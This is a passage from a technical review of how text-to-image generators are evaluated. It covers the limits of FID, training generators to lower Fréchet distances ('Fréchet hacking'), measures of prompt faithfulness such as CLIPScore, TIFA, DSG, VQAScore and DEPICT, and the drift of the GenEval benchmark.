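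$$\text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x - T(x)))^2\big]$$

and the shares of 2,048 perpendicular directions add up to the FID.

At 50 steps the FID was 14.6, and a single direction in Inception's feature space accounted for 24 per cent of it. The next two directions accounted for 3.8 and 2.5 per cent. Such directions have no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs closest to each description, and the difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave each concept a direction. The main direction was mostly simplicity of composition, and the generated images were simpler than the photographs.

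Lee and Kim then increased the number of steps from 15 to 50. Two thirds of the resulting rise in FID was along that one direction, because the images became simpler still. The label "simplicity" is only approximate, since the simplicity concept measured by itself accounted for about two fifths of the rise. They did this analysis only for steps, so it may not explain why stronger guidance raises FID.

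On this evidence, FID reflects a real difference, which is that COCO's photographs are more cluttered than Stable Diffusion's pictures. But someone who asks for a cat on a sofa may be happy without the cables, mugs and laundry of a typical living room, and it would be odd to call their absence a loss of quality. DINOv2 doesn't remove the problem, because when Lee and Kim repeated the analysis with its features, the main direction was again simplicity of composition.

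The same change to a generator can even improve or worsen its FID, depending on the reference photographs. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six reference collections, using the same range of steps and prompts matched to each collection. As ImageReward scores rose, FID improved on two collections of faces and got worse on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. It hardly changed on MJHQ-30K, a set selected for its looks. Extra steps shifted the average features in a similar direction in all six comparisons, which brought the generated images closer to the face collections but further from COCO.

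Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly packed each collection is in feature space. Face photographs lie close together, while everyday scenes are scattered. On FFHQ, changes in FID almost perfectly followed changes in precision, and on ImageNet they followed recall much more closely. For a scattered collection, a loss of variety can outweigh an improvement in individual images. Packing explained 71 per cent of the variation in how FID responded to extra steps, and the pattern held with DINOv2's features and with a kernel distance.

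Six collections are very few for such a claim, and two of them contain only faces. COCO is also slightly more tightly packed than MJHQ-30K, yet FID got worse on COCO and stayed flat on MJHQ-30K, so the subject of the images may matter as much as how tightly packed they are. Lee and Pak suggest using concentrated collections such as FFHQ as the reference. That would make FID behave more sensibly, but we can learn little from a generator's portraits about how it would draw a scene with specified numbers of different objects.

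### Training a generator to lower FID

For years researchers used FID only to choose between generators. The formula is smooth, so a training program can in principle calculate how to adjust a generator to reduce it. But a reliable FID takes about 50,000 images, while one training step usually handles about a thousand. Tracing the effect of every adjustment through 50,000 images at each step would take far too much computation.

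Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got around this with running averages. At each step the generator makes 1,024 images, and the program updates the mean of their features:

$$m_t = 0.999\,m_{t-1} + 0.001\,m_{\text{batch}}$$

It does the same for the average product of every pair of features, which together with the mean gives the covariance. The distance therefore depends on many earlier images, but the program treats those as fixed and computes gradients only through the latest 1,024. The program uses real photographs only once, before training, to compute the reference mean and covariance.

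Yang and colleagues call the method FD-loss and apply it to generators that other researchers have already trained. One of these, pMF-B, turns noise into an image in a single step and started with an FID of 3.31. Training with the distance computed from each batch alone raised its FID to 3.84, while using running averages lowered it to 0.81. Larger generators reached 0.72, far below the 1.68 of the real validation photographs.

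Like the lookup table of training images, a generator that trains on the exact reference statistics can match them more closely than fresh photographs do, so it can score better than real photographs. Sampling error alone added about 0.63 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so at a score of 0.72 there is probably almost no difference left for FID to measure.

A lower FID doesn't guarantee better images, at least once a generator has been trained on FID. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images from the same ImageNet category, and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked better. Participants chose the best generator, pMF-H, less often than the real photographs, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. This version of pMF-H was trained on three encoders, so the study didn't directly test the models with an FID of 0.72.

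To get a broader measure, Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance with six encoders: Inception, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, the classifier ConvNeXt, and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text as CLIP did. The raw distances have very different sizes, so they divided each one by the distance of the real validation photographs and averaged the six ratios:

$$\text{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{FD}_i(\text{generated},\,\text{training photographs})}{\text{FD}_i(\text{validation photographs},\,\text{training photographs})}$$

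Real validation photographs score exactly 1 on this measure, and the generators' scores were far from that. The table shows two of the smaller generators before and after training, first with Inception alone and then with Inception, SigLIP 2 and MAE together.

| Generator | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| JiT-B, original | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B, trained on Inception | 0.76 | 22.48 |
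| JiT-B, trained on three encoders | 1.00 | 5.53 |
| pMF-B, original | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B, trained on Inception | 0.77 | 10.66 |
| pMF-B, trained on three encoders | 0.85 | 3.50 |

The most striking case is JiT-B, whose FID fell by four fifths while its FDr6 rose by nearly half. Some of that increase may come from the reduction in sampling steps, since the original JiT-B takes 50 and the trained version takes one. For pMF-B and the other generators that already worked in one step, training on Inception alone lowered both scores.

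However, in two other experiments with pMF-B, FID improved while FDr6 got worse, with no change in the number of steps. In the first, Yang and colleagues stored the features of 500,000 earlier images instead of using running averages, so most of the features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID still fell from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67. In the second, they tried to improve the Inception Score and FID as much as possible, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The Inception Score reached 660 and FID fell to 2.09, both better than the original generator's, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and FDr6 was 50.66.

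Conversely, training pMF-B on DINOv2's features alone worsened its FID from 3.31 to 4.89, while FDr6 fell to 8.47. Yang and colleagues judged that training on newer encoders like DINOv2 gave objects better structure than training on Inception did, but a researcher choosing by FID would have rejected those models.

FDr6 is also easier to lower than it seems, because a generator can train on some of the encoders in the average. The best version of pMF-H had an FDr6 of 1.89, a score that seems close to that of real photographs. Its ratio was 0.46 for Inception and 0.35 for MAE, both of which it had trained on, but 5.77 for CLIP, which it had not trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is one reason they asked people to vote.

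### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (August 2026) calls this failure "Fréchet hacking". The Fréchet distance used in training keeps falling while the images, or their distances under other encoders, stop improving or get worse. In the simplest demonstration, the experimenters froze the generator, pMF-B, and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it is plainly visible.

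They also followed JiT-B as it trained on Inception's features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception distance fell by 29.4 per cent and its CLIP distance rose by 8.5 per cent. The earlier objection about sampling steps doesn't apply here, because the generator produced images in a single step at both points.

The proposed remedy is to add an encoder that keeps changing during training. The training program alternates between adjusting this encoder to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible and adjusting the generator to reduce it. This resembles a GAN, except that the encoder outputs features for a Fréchet distance instead of classifying each image as real or generated. Training could increase the distance simply by scaling up the encoder's features, since multiplying them all by 10 would multiply the distance by 100. The program therefore rescales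 the features so that those of real images always have the same spread in every direction. When the experimenters left out this rescaling, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

With the safeguard, the changing encoder improved results even when they were measured with encoders not used in training. For the larger JiT-L, the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP fell from 5.46 with ordinary FD-loss to 3.20. Oddly, the changing encoder worked best when it started as Inception, although adding a second frozen copy of Inception made every score worse. A generator can learn to exploit whatever a fixed encoder doesn't detect, but it has less time to do so when the encoder keeps changing. The main evidence for this remedy is more Fréchet distances and some sample images, and a vote like the one Yang and colleagues held would be a better test.

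### The evidence in FID's favour

The same experiments also give FID some support. In the vote, people preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the originals in all three families tested. Those generators were trained with Inception and two other encoders, so the votes are better evidence for Fréchet distances in general than for FID in particular. But Yang and colleagues also found that pMF-B's images looked better after training with Inception alone. Lowering FID can improve images for a while, but problems arise when training continues to lower it after the useful differences between generated and real images have gone.

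Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defend FID for more limited uses. A very high score reliably indicates that training has failed, and a falling score that it is progressing. They add that when the settings of a single generator are adjusted, a lower FID usually means better pictures, an impression based on conversations with people who together had trained more than 10,000 generative models. The sampling settings in Lee and Kim's work are a clear exception. The risk is greatest when comparing generators with different designs or training methods, the comparison made in published rankings.

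Koo and colleagues report seemingly stronger support for FID. They compared several measures with votes from the PartiPrompts Arena, a website where people chose between images that different generators had made from the same prompt. FID had a squared correlation of 0.70 with the votes, compared with 0.12 for the CLIP score, which measures how close an image and its prompt are in CLIP's feature space.

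This result has two weaknesses. It covers only four generators, and the comparison is partly circular. The website had no real photographs for its prompts, so Koo and colleagues used the image that voters liked best for each prompt as the reference. The most popular generator, SDXL, presumably supplied many of those images, which would give it a low FID almost automatically.

They also tested nine newer generators with COCO photographs as the reference, and FID did much worse. Voters on a public leaderboard ranked FLUX.1 [dev] first and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo second, but FID ranked them fifth and last. The DINOv2 distance did no better, ranking them seventh and last. Votes reflect more than realism, so these results don't contradict the finding by Stein and colleagues that DINOv2 matches human judgments of what looks real. But the results suggest that switching to DINOv2, as Stein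 and colleagues proposed, won't turn FID into a measure of what people want from a prompt.

One reason is that FID takes no account of prompts. As Koo and colleagues point out, a generator that swapped cats and dogs, drawing each when asked for the other, could still have an FID near zero. Their own measure, the conditional Fréchet distance, compares real and generated images separately for each prompt $c$ and then averages:

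$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\|m_{r|c}-m_{g|c}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_{r|c}+C_{g|c}-2(C_{r|c}C_{g|c})^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

Here $m_{r|c}$ and $C_{r|c}$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features for that prompt, and $m_{g|c}$ and $C_{g|c}$ are those of the generated ones. If dogs have a feature value of $+1$ and cats $-1$, the swapped generator is off by 2 on every prompt, so the conditional distance is 4. Most prompts have only one image, which is too few to calculate a mean and covariance, so the method estimates them from how image features vary with text features across all prompts.

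The conditional distance barely improved on FID for the PartiPrompts votes, with a squared correlation of 0.73 against 0.70. It did much better on HPDv2, a larger collection of human rankings that covers nine generators and real photographs, where it reached 0.97 against FID's 0.70. The CLIP score's squared correlation there was 0.63, but squaring hid the fact that the correlation was negative. The score matched human preferences on only 16 per cent of pairs, ranking the ten sources almost backwards. On the nine newer generators, the conditional distance placed FLUX.1 [dev] fourth and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo seventh, which was closer to the voters' order than FID's ranking but still some way from it.

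## What it means for an image to match its prompt

A generator that swaps cats and dogs can have a good FID, but it fails at prompt faithfulness.

The usual way to define faithfulness exactly is to treat the prompt as a set of claims about the picture and check whether each one is true. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) drew on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on meaning to define such a claim as one that is true or false of the image and can't be split into smaller claims of the same kind. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" contains seven: there are bicycles, there are four of them, they are white, there are cows, there are three of them, they are plastic, and the bicycles are in front of the cows. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call these claims atoms. An image literally satisfies its prompt when every atom is true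 of it.

A prompt's literal meaning can differ from what the user had in mind. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes how people struggle to put the picture they want into words, and tries to help by showing them images to choose between. But a researcher who scores thousands of images usually has only the prompts to go on. Most measures therefore test whether an image matches the literal prompt, with some assumptions about intent where a literal reading gives silly results.

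### Where a literal reading runs into trouble

Some mismatches between an image and its prompt are obvious without a careful definition. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes images that seem unrelated to the prompt, which a generator produces when it misinterprets the words. Cases are harder to judge when sensible people could disagree about what the words require.

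The bicycle prompt doesn't specify the weather, the setting or whether the picture should be a photograph, so any choice is acceptable. Many systems fill in such details by using a language model to expand the prompt before passing it to the generator. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, a request for two backpacks becomes a description of a black one and a navy one on a wooden floor. Kamath and colleagues still compare the image with the original request, so the floor doesn't affect the result. This is fair to the generator, but someone who imagined two backpacks on a beach doesn't get the image they wanted, even though it is faithful to their prompt.

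Additions are harder to ignore. If a horse is standing next to the three cows, all seven claims are still true, and a checker that only looks for the requested items will miss the horse. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving image generators, addresses a related problem, unrequested visual styles, by asking a VLM four extra yes/no questions about each image. But penalising every addition would be wrong, because the bicycles have to stand on something. Adding the horse is worse than adding grass because a person who wanted a horse would have asked for one.

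People read "only" or "exactly" into a prompt without noticing. Cho and colleagues used a prompt describing a sign that says "no dogs". When a generated sign also had other text on it, the vision-language model accepted it, but human raters did not, because they took the prompt to mean that the sign should say only that. Similarly, if a prompt asks for four bicycles, most people would call a picture of five wrong, even though it does contain four.

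A prompt can also have two reasonable readings. "In front of the cows" might mean closer to the camera or near the cows' faces, and these are opposite places if the cows are facing away. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", which experts matched to a photograph of a child holding the glass at their side, not to one of a child looking through it. But all ten crowdworkers who checked the caption accepted it for both photographs. If a scoring method allows only one right answer, one reading is marked wrong even when the person who wrote the prompt would have been happy with either.

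Negation and figurative language both mention things that shouldn't appear. "A street with no people" names people, and a checker that looks for everything the prompt names will mark down an empty street. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, study the figurative version. For the prompt "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", a generator may draw a dragon, and a simple check will reward it because the dragon is in the prompt and in the picture. They write the rule behind such checks as

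$$\forall c \in C_x:\; G_I(c)$$

where $C_x$ is everything that prompt $x$ mentions and $G_I(c)$ means that $c$ is recognisable in image $I$. The rule would work better if it covered only the things that should exist in the scene, and also required the others to be absent. But then someone has to decide which things those are. The dragon sentence is a fairly easy case, because it only makes a claim about the island's shape. A prompt that calls birds "black arrows" does literally say that they are arrows, so here literal satisfaction and intent conflict.

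Ma and colleagues gave 193 prompts of this sort, in four languages, to five generators, and had GPT-5.5 score every picture from 0 to 3 on four questions. More than 70 per cent of the pictures got full marks for keeping the real subject, and similar shares did for making a plausible scene and for conveying the meaning. Only 33.6 per cent got full marks for keeping the figurative object out, and 57.9 per cent scored 0 or 1. These scores are a model's judgments, not people's. Oddly, DALL-E 2, released in 2022, came within two points of the best generator on the combined 100-point score. Either newer generators are hardly better at this, or the combined score hides the improvement.

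It is often unclear whether an image has the style its prompt asks for. A picture either looks like a watercolour or doesn't, but people have no agreed standard for "highly detailed". When Cho and colleagues compared three VLMs with human raters on questions about style, the models' answers matched the raters' only 21 to 24 per cent of the time, and the raters often disagreed with one another about such subjective details. Some questions need specialist knowledge, such as whether a picture is in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Others are hard to answer by looking, such as whether an image is "8k". Someone who types that probably wants a crisp picture and would not check the number of pixels.

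Finally, some prompts describe nothing visible. Kamath and colleagues quote an earlier benchmark's prompt about the rich flavours of an aged wine that "tantalized the palate". A picture of a wine glass or a delighted drinker would suit it, but neither could show the flavour. Even an ordinary caption can contain an invisible claim. Cho and colleagues' question generator turned a sentence about giraffes in "their enclosure" into a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

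Researchers mostly leave such material out of their tests. Kamath and colleagues build their prompts from templates, so it never arises. *FiRe* (2026), which describes a method for checking and refining generated images, does not screen its prompts, but it discards over 91 per cent of the expressions that are hard to verify visually before it writes any questions. It then drops about 80 per cent of the rest, so fewer than 2 per cent are ever checked. The method scored about as well on prompts containing these expressions as on concrete ones, but those scores are weak evidence of how well it handled the vague parts. Literal faithfulness is undefined for the wine sentence, so when people say which picture suits it better, they are judging something closer to preference.

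### Matching as similarity

CLIPScore treats matching as overall similarity. If $c$ is CLIP's list of features for the text and $v$ its list for the image, the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Here $\cos(c,v)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in CLIP's feature space. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found that the cosine ran from about 0 to 0.4 in practice, so they multiplied it by 2.5 to spread the scores between 0 and 1.

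CLIPScore is used to measure how well an image matches its prompt, but it was designed to judge captions that a program has written for a photograph. It was good at detecting wrong objects. Given a true caption and one with a noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the true one higher 87.2 per cent of the time. It did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture. No single score counts as a good match for all generated images, either. Cho and colleagues note that 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

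Similarity is also a poor test of how the parts of a prompt fit together. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, say that CLIP's text encoder can act as a "bag of words", confusing a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. "Three plastic bicycles in front of four white cows" has the same words as the original bicycle prompt, but the numbers, colour and material have each moved to the other kind of object. A score that ignored word order would be the same for both prompts.

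Winoground tests whether a method can match photographs to captions that use the same words in a different order. Thrush and colleagues collected 400 examples, each with two photographs and two such captions. In one example, some plants surround a lightbulb in the first photograph, and a lightbulb surrounds some plants in the second. A method passes the text test on an example if it scores the right caption higher for both photographs. It passes the image test if it scores the right photograph higher for both captions, and the group test if it passes both.

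Random scores would pass the text test a quarter of the time, and the image test equally often, because each requires two independent comparisons to come out right. The group test requires both correct pairs to score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 16.7 per cent.

CLIP scored 30.75 per cent on the text test, 10.50 on the image test and 8.00 on the group test, while crowdworkers scored 89.50, 88.50 and 85.50. CLIP could do worse than chance because its errors weren't random. A method that gives the same photograph the higher score whichever caption it is given will always fail the image test, whereas random guessing would sometimes pass.

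Some of these failures are not about word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier analysis in which 19.5 per cent of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent had unusual wording. But these examples are too few to account for CLIP's group score. Lin and colleagues also sorted the examples by the skills they require. A larger version of CLIP passed the group test on only 13 per cent of the basic examples involving attributes such as colour.

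### Matching as a checklist

A checklist ties each property to its object. The older way to make one is with an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises. GenEval, a popular benchmark of this type, counts the boxes to check numbers, uses CLIP to identify the colour inside a box, and compares the boxes' coordinates to check positions.

This approach treats an image as matching its prompt if the right boxes are in the right places. For the bicycle prompt, it could check both kinds of object, both counts and the colour white. It has no test for plastic, and it can't check "in front of" because it only covers left, right, above and below. It can also misjudge those positions. Kamath and colleagues point out that a suitcase under a table may fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

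Questions in ordinary language can cover much more. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, used GPT-3, a language model, to extract the elements of each prompt and write two questions about each one. For the "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are whether there are three dogs and how many dogs there are, with the choices 1 to 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the method discards those on which the two models disagree. A VLM then answers the remaining questions from the image, and faithfulness is the share it gets right:

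$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $a_i$ is the expected answer, $\hat a_i$ is the VLM's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

On a sample of 30 prompts, Cho and colleagues judged that only 78.5 per cent of TIFA's questions covered a single fact and only 65.4 per cent were unique. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" test the same thing, so using both counts the motorcycle twice. A VLM's answers could also contradict each other, for example that there was no motorcycle and that the motorcycle was blue.

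Their Davidsonian Scene Graph, or DSG, is designed to prevent this. A language model lists the atoms, turns each one into a yes/no question, and then records which questions depend on others. "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", so the program skips the colour question if the answer to the other is no. On the same 30 prompts, 96.5 per cent of DSG's questions were about a single fact and 97.5 per cent were unique.

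A skipped question can be counted in two ways. Suppose the picture shows four white bicycles and no cows. Three atoms are true, the existence of cows is false, and the other three depend on the cows. If the skipped questions are left out of the average, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If they count as failures, it is 3/7, or 0.43. Hu and colleagues told their human raters to use the second method and count a missing object's properties and relations as missing too. They also told raters to treat objects as more important than attributes, relations and activities, although TIFA's formula gives every question the same weight.

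Splitting a prompt into separate questions can lose important connections between its parts. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that DSG generated questions about whether "the someone" was happy and whether there was another person. Both answers could be yes even if the angry person were the one on the phone.

Early evidence on whether checklists are better than similarity measures is mixed. In tests by Hu and colleagues, TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 800 images, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. But *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon and colleagues, 2024) compared measures by how well they ordered and separated images with different errors, and found that neither TIFA nor DSG did significantly better than CLIPScore. The measures did especially poorly on a hard set of errors that generators had made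 naturally. A checklist makes errors easier to locate, but its score can be wrong if the questions are poor or the VLM answers them incorrectly.

### Matching as one yes or no

Lin and colleagues avoid splitting the prompt. Their VQAScore puts a single question about the whole text to a VLM and uses the probability of the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘\{prompt\}’?”})$$

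The prompt keeps its word order, and the model can match each person with the right mood. Using the probability also keeps some information about doubtful cases that a plain yes would lose.

On this view, a picture matches its prompt if a capable reader would accept the prompt as a description of it. However, the score does not show what went wrong. A score of 0.6 reflects the VLM's uncertainty about its answer, not the share of the prompt that is right. The VLM might be unsure whether there are three cows or four, or it might have counted correctly but be unsure whether one wrong number should make the answer no.

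### Matching as agreement

Even a checklist of good questions can have the wrong expected answers. DSG and several later methods expect every answer to be "yes". For "a street with no people", a generated question might be "Are there people in the street?", to which the correct answer is "no". Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *DEPICT* that the correct answer was "no" for 87 per cent of the questions generated from negated captions, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary captions.

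Their method, DEPICT, puts each question to a VLM twice. The first time the model sees only the image, and the second time only the prompt. If $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities of "yes" from the image and the text, and $\bar p_v$ and $\bar p_t$ the probabilities of "no", the agreement is

$$a = p_v\,p_t + \bar p_v\,\bar p_t$$

For an empty street, the probability of "yes" might be 0.05 based on the picture and 0.02 based on the prompt. If the remaining probability all goes to "no", the agreement is $0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.93$. A method that always treated "yes" as the right answer would give the same correct picture a score of only 0.05.

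Each question then gets the weight $|p_t - \bar p_t|$. If the prompt doesn't mention the weather, the model should assign about equal probability to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the sky is cloudy, so the question will hardly count. This is a sensible way to treat details the prompt leaves open, but it would not help with the wine sentence. The text clearly supports a "yes" to whether the wine has a rich flavour, so that question would get a high weight even though it can't be answered from a picture. DEPICT relies on its question writer to avoid such questions.

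The final score is the average of the weighted agreement and VQAScore. Ramos and colleagues combine the two because a checklist can lose the context, while a single question can miss a small error.

In a test of negation, a model had to choose the one correct caption for a photograph from four. With the same questions and the same VLM, expecting "yes" every time gave 19 per cent accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while scoring by agreement gave 88 per cent. VQAScore reached 85 per cent with a single question, because that question includes the word "no". The combined score was 87 per cent. Agreement therefore mainly corrects a fault in checklists rather than a problem shared by all methods.

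On Winoground, which VLM a method uses makes a large difference. These are the group scores from Thrush and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Ramos and colleagues:

| Method | Network | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | none | 85.5 |
| Random scores | none | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 8.0 |
| TIFA | CLIP-FlanT5 (2024) | 16.0 |
| DSG | CLIP-FlanT5 (2024) | 9.8 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 (2024) | 46.0 |
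| DSG | Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 75.5 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 |

DSG with the newer network does about as well as VQAScore with the older one. With either network, VQAScore's single question beats DSG's checklist by 30 points or more, as we might expect on a test that depends entirely on how the words fit together. DEPICT gains nothing over VQAScore on these short captions. Ramos and colleagues also acknowledge that, because DEPICT uses the same VLM to answer from the image and from the text, a mistaken assumption that affects both answers will look like agreement.

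### Six atoms right and one wrong

Suppose a generator returns a picture of three white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. A VLM assigns a probability of 0.99 to the right answer for six of the seven atoms, and 0.10 to there being four bicycles. There are at least three ways to combine these numbers.

The arithmetic mean is $(6 \times 0.99 + 0.10)/7 = 0.86$. The geometric mean, which multiplies the seven numbers and takes the seventh root, is $(0.99^6 \times 0.10)^{1/7} = 0.71$. A strict rule that requires every atom to be right gives 0. Kamath and colleagues use both means in their measure, Soft-TIFA, and apply the strict rule when people judge.

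The arithmetic mean gives credit for partial success and weights every atom equally. A missing bicycle lowers the score by about a seventh, as would cows made of the wrong material. This suits someone who wants an amusing picture and won't count the bicycles. The strict rule treats the prompt as a specification, so a picture that violates any part of it is useless. That would be right for a shop advertising four bicycles, which can't use a picture of three, but the rule also scores this near miss no higher than an unrelated picture.

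The geometric mean is a compromise that gives credit for partial success, but success elsewhere can't fully make up for a serious failure, and if any atom scores 0, so does the picture. Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole prompt is right, although 0.71 is a generous score for a picture that fails the strict rule. If the seven probabilities were independent, the chance that everything was right would be their product, only 0.09.

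The geometric mean is also sensitive to how confident the VLM is. If the probability for four bicycles fell from 0.10 to 0.01, the geometric mean would drop from 0.71 to 0.51, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.86 to 0.85. Yet the image would be the same, and both probabilities would still mean a clear no. Two VLMs that give the same answer to every question could therefore score the same image very differently.

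With both means, an error also lowers the score less in a longer prompt. With three atoms, two at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.69 and the geometric mean is 0.46. With ten atoms, nine at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the means are 0.90 and 0.79. The strict rule has the opposite bias, since each extra atom is another chance to fail.

Generators seem much better when scored by the share of atoms they get right than by the share of prompts they get entirely right. Kamath and colleagues tested six generators with expanded prompts, and Qwen-Image was the strongest. When people checked its images, 85.3 per cent of the atoms were right, but only 35.8 per cent of the prompts were entirely right. Each prompt had between three and ten atoms, with equally many prompts of each length. If each atom had an independent 85.3 per cent chance of being right, about 38 per cent of the prompts would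 be entirely right, so most of the difference comes from the choice of scoring rule.

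## How well automatic judges of prompt matching agree with people

Few research teams can pay people to check every atom each time they adjust a generator. Most published claims about prompt faithfulness therefore rely on an automatic judge, and are only as reliable as that judge's agreement with people. That agreement can worsen after publication, because the judge stays fixed while the generators' pictures change.

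### GenEval and its audit

The best-documented case is GenEval, the detector-based benchmark. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt released it in 2023 with 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counts, colours, positions, and two objects with a colour each. Its program marks each image right or wrong, and the overall score is the plain average of the six category accuracies (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). At release, the program's verdicts matched people's on 83 per cent of images, and on 91 per cent of those where the human raters all agreed. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other generators later reported GenEval scores as primary evidence.

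Kamath and colleagues checked the benchmark again in December 2025. They took eight generators released between 2022 and 2025 and had each one draw all 553 prompts. Six of the eight also drew longer, rewritten versions. Three people judged every image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The raters answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that a dog with two faces would count against quality and not against the match. These are seven of the results for the original prompts:

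| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. They trace it to GenEval's detector, which was trained on COCO's everyday photographs and is now applied to other kinds of pictures. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's table but labelled Bagel's a bench. Toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or in someone's hand, and things in the sky tend to be birds. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a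 bird.

The widening gap is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 17 per cent of correct images and wrongly accepts 17 per cent of incorrect ones, and that these rates never change. If people accept a share $h$ of a generator's images, the judge's score is

$$0.83\,h + 0.17\,(1-h)$$

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, where $h$ is 0.425, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the formula gives 45, almost exactly the real GenEval score. For Gemini, where $h$ is 0.931, there are hardly any incorrect images to accept by mistake, so the formula gives 78, which is 15 points too low. Most of the gap could therefore appear without the detector getting any worse at judging images.

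However, a judge with the same error rates for every generator would rank the generators correctly, because the formula always rises with $h$. GenEval scores Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people put Gemini ahead by 5.4. The detector must therefore make more mistakes on Gemini's pictures than on Bagel's, which fits the explanation by Kamath and colleagues.

Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval over the previous best generator. The detector's error varies by almost 9 points among the four newest generators in the audit, so a gain of 2 or 3 points may reflect the style of the pictures more than their accuracy. These four generators, one of which dates from August 2024, also have little room left to improve, since people accepted between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent of the images from each when the prompts were rewritten.

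Rewriting the prompts can also change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. In the audit, FLUX.1 [dev] scored 62.9 on the original prompts and 79.6 on the rewritten ones. *PixelUMM* (2026) still uses GenEval to compare generators, and its table lists FLUX.1 [dev] at 0.82, level with Z-Image-Turbo and 0.05 behind Qwen-Image. That gap equals 5 points on the audit's scale, less than a third of the change from rewriting. Other developers have begun to give GenEval less weight. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) lists it as a "legacy" test, on the grounds that its rankings can differ greatly from people's preferences and that small differences between high scores are hard to interpret.

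### The replacement and its judge

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder for generators and easier to judge. Its 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 atoms, include the one about the bicycles and cows. Half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside COCO, the counts go up to seven, and the relations include "behind" and verbs such as "chasing". People judged images for half of the benchmark. Qwen-Image had the best result at release, with 35.8 per cent of prompts entirely right. Longer prompts were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58 per cent of the three-atom prompts right, but only 4 per cent of those with ten.

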